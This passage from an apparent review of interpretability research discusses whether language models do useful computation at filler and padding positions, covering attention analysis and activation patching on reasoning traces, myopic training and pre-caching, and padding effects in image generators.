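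Running each model's experiments on the other could separate these explanations. Blocking DeepSeek V3's dots from the question on one-fact addition would show whether its gain of about 18 points needs the relay. Transplanting filler between multiplication problems in Qwen3-235B would show whether the model stores anything about the question there when it can. Moving Qwen's counting filler before the question would be easier. If Qwen's gain comes only from redistribution, it might survive the move, whereas DeepSeek V3's gain did not.

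### Written reasoning in place of dots

Attention and intervention agree better for text that carries content. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each model writes out its reasoning and then a separate answer. Zhang and colleagues first measured attention from the answer to six segments of the text, using 100 mathematics problems per model. The reasoning received a substantial share, more than the original question but less than the answer's own earlier tokens.

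Some attention heads in the middle layers followed the reasoning in order, attending to its beginning when the model began its answer and moving forward as the answer progressed. In other heads, a high total of attention to the reasoning was misleading. One head in the first layer of the 8-billion-parameter model spread its attention almost evenly over punctuation and prepositions, so the reasoning received a lot of it mainly because it was long.

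Zhang and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Changing the internal states at key reasoning tokens could flip the answer, and the results suggest a flow of information in the middle layers. These findings support the attention analysis, but they come from a controlled setting, so they don't show how often answers to ordinary mathematics problems depend on a particular step.

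The same order of work works well for filler. Researchers can use the attention map to narrow down which layers, heads and positions to test, and then check them by intervention. The intervention matters more when the filler is dots, because the text doesn't show which of a hundred identical tokens might hold an important value.

### Whether training makes idle positions useful

Researchers can also intervene during training. Normally, errors at later positions change how the model processes earlier ones, so it can learn to compute something early because it will help later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this pre-caching. The paper's "myopic" training removes the signal from later positions, so the model is trained to use each position only to predict the next token. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones, but can use only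 what the model computed there for that prediction.

For a model with parameters $\theta$, let $\theta_i$ be the copy that the model uses at position $i$, and let $\ell_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$. The usual training signal is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

Myopic training keeps only the terms with $j = i$.

Myopic training can lead to much larger errors than normal training. In one artificial task, the correct output was sometimes the current number and sometimes a sum of sines of the ten previous numbers. Computing each sine as its number arrives doesn't help with the current output but makes later ones much easier. When 30% of the outputs were sums, a small transformer reached an error of 0.003 with normal training and 1.03 with myopic training. The myopic result was not much better than the 1.26 that a model would get by always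 answering zero.

Models need much less of this for ordinary text. With the GPT-2 architecture, myopic training raised the prediction loss only from 3.28 to 3.40, whereas a model that couldn't use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Most of the useful information at earlier positions is therefore a by-product of predicting the next word. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size when Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

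Dots should depend on pre-caching more than words do. The next token after a dot is usually another dot, and working out Mozart's age at that position doesn't help predict the next dot. Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers padded with extra zeros. They found evidence that pre-caching was responsible for the useful computation at filler positions, and that myopic models may be unable to use those positions. This supports the idea that models can do useful computation at filler positions, but a model trained to multiply may use its padding differently from a general language model given a row of dots in a prompt.

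Many image generators use padding tokens to extend every text prompt to a fixed length and leave those tokens unmasked, so the padding can influence the picture. In *Padding Tone* (2025), Michael Toker and colleagues replaced the internal states of the padding or of the words to see which ones affected the image. Depending on the model, padding could affect the image while the model encoded the text, affect it while the model generated the picture, or have practically no effect. The outcome was related to the model's architecture and to whether its developers had trained the text encoder along with the image generator or kept it frozen.
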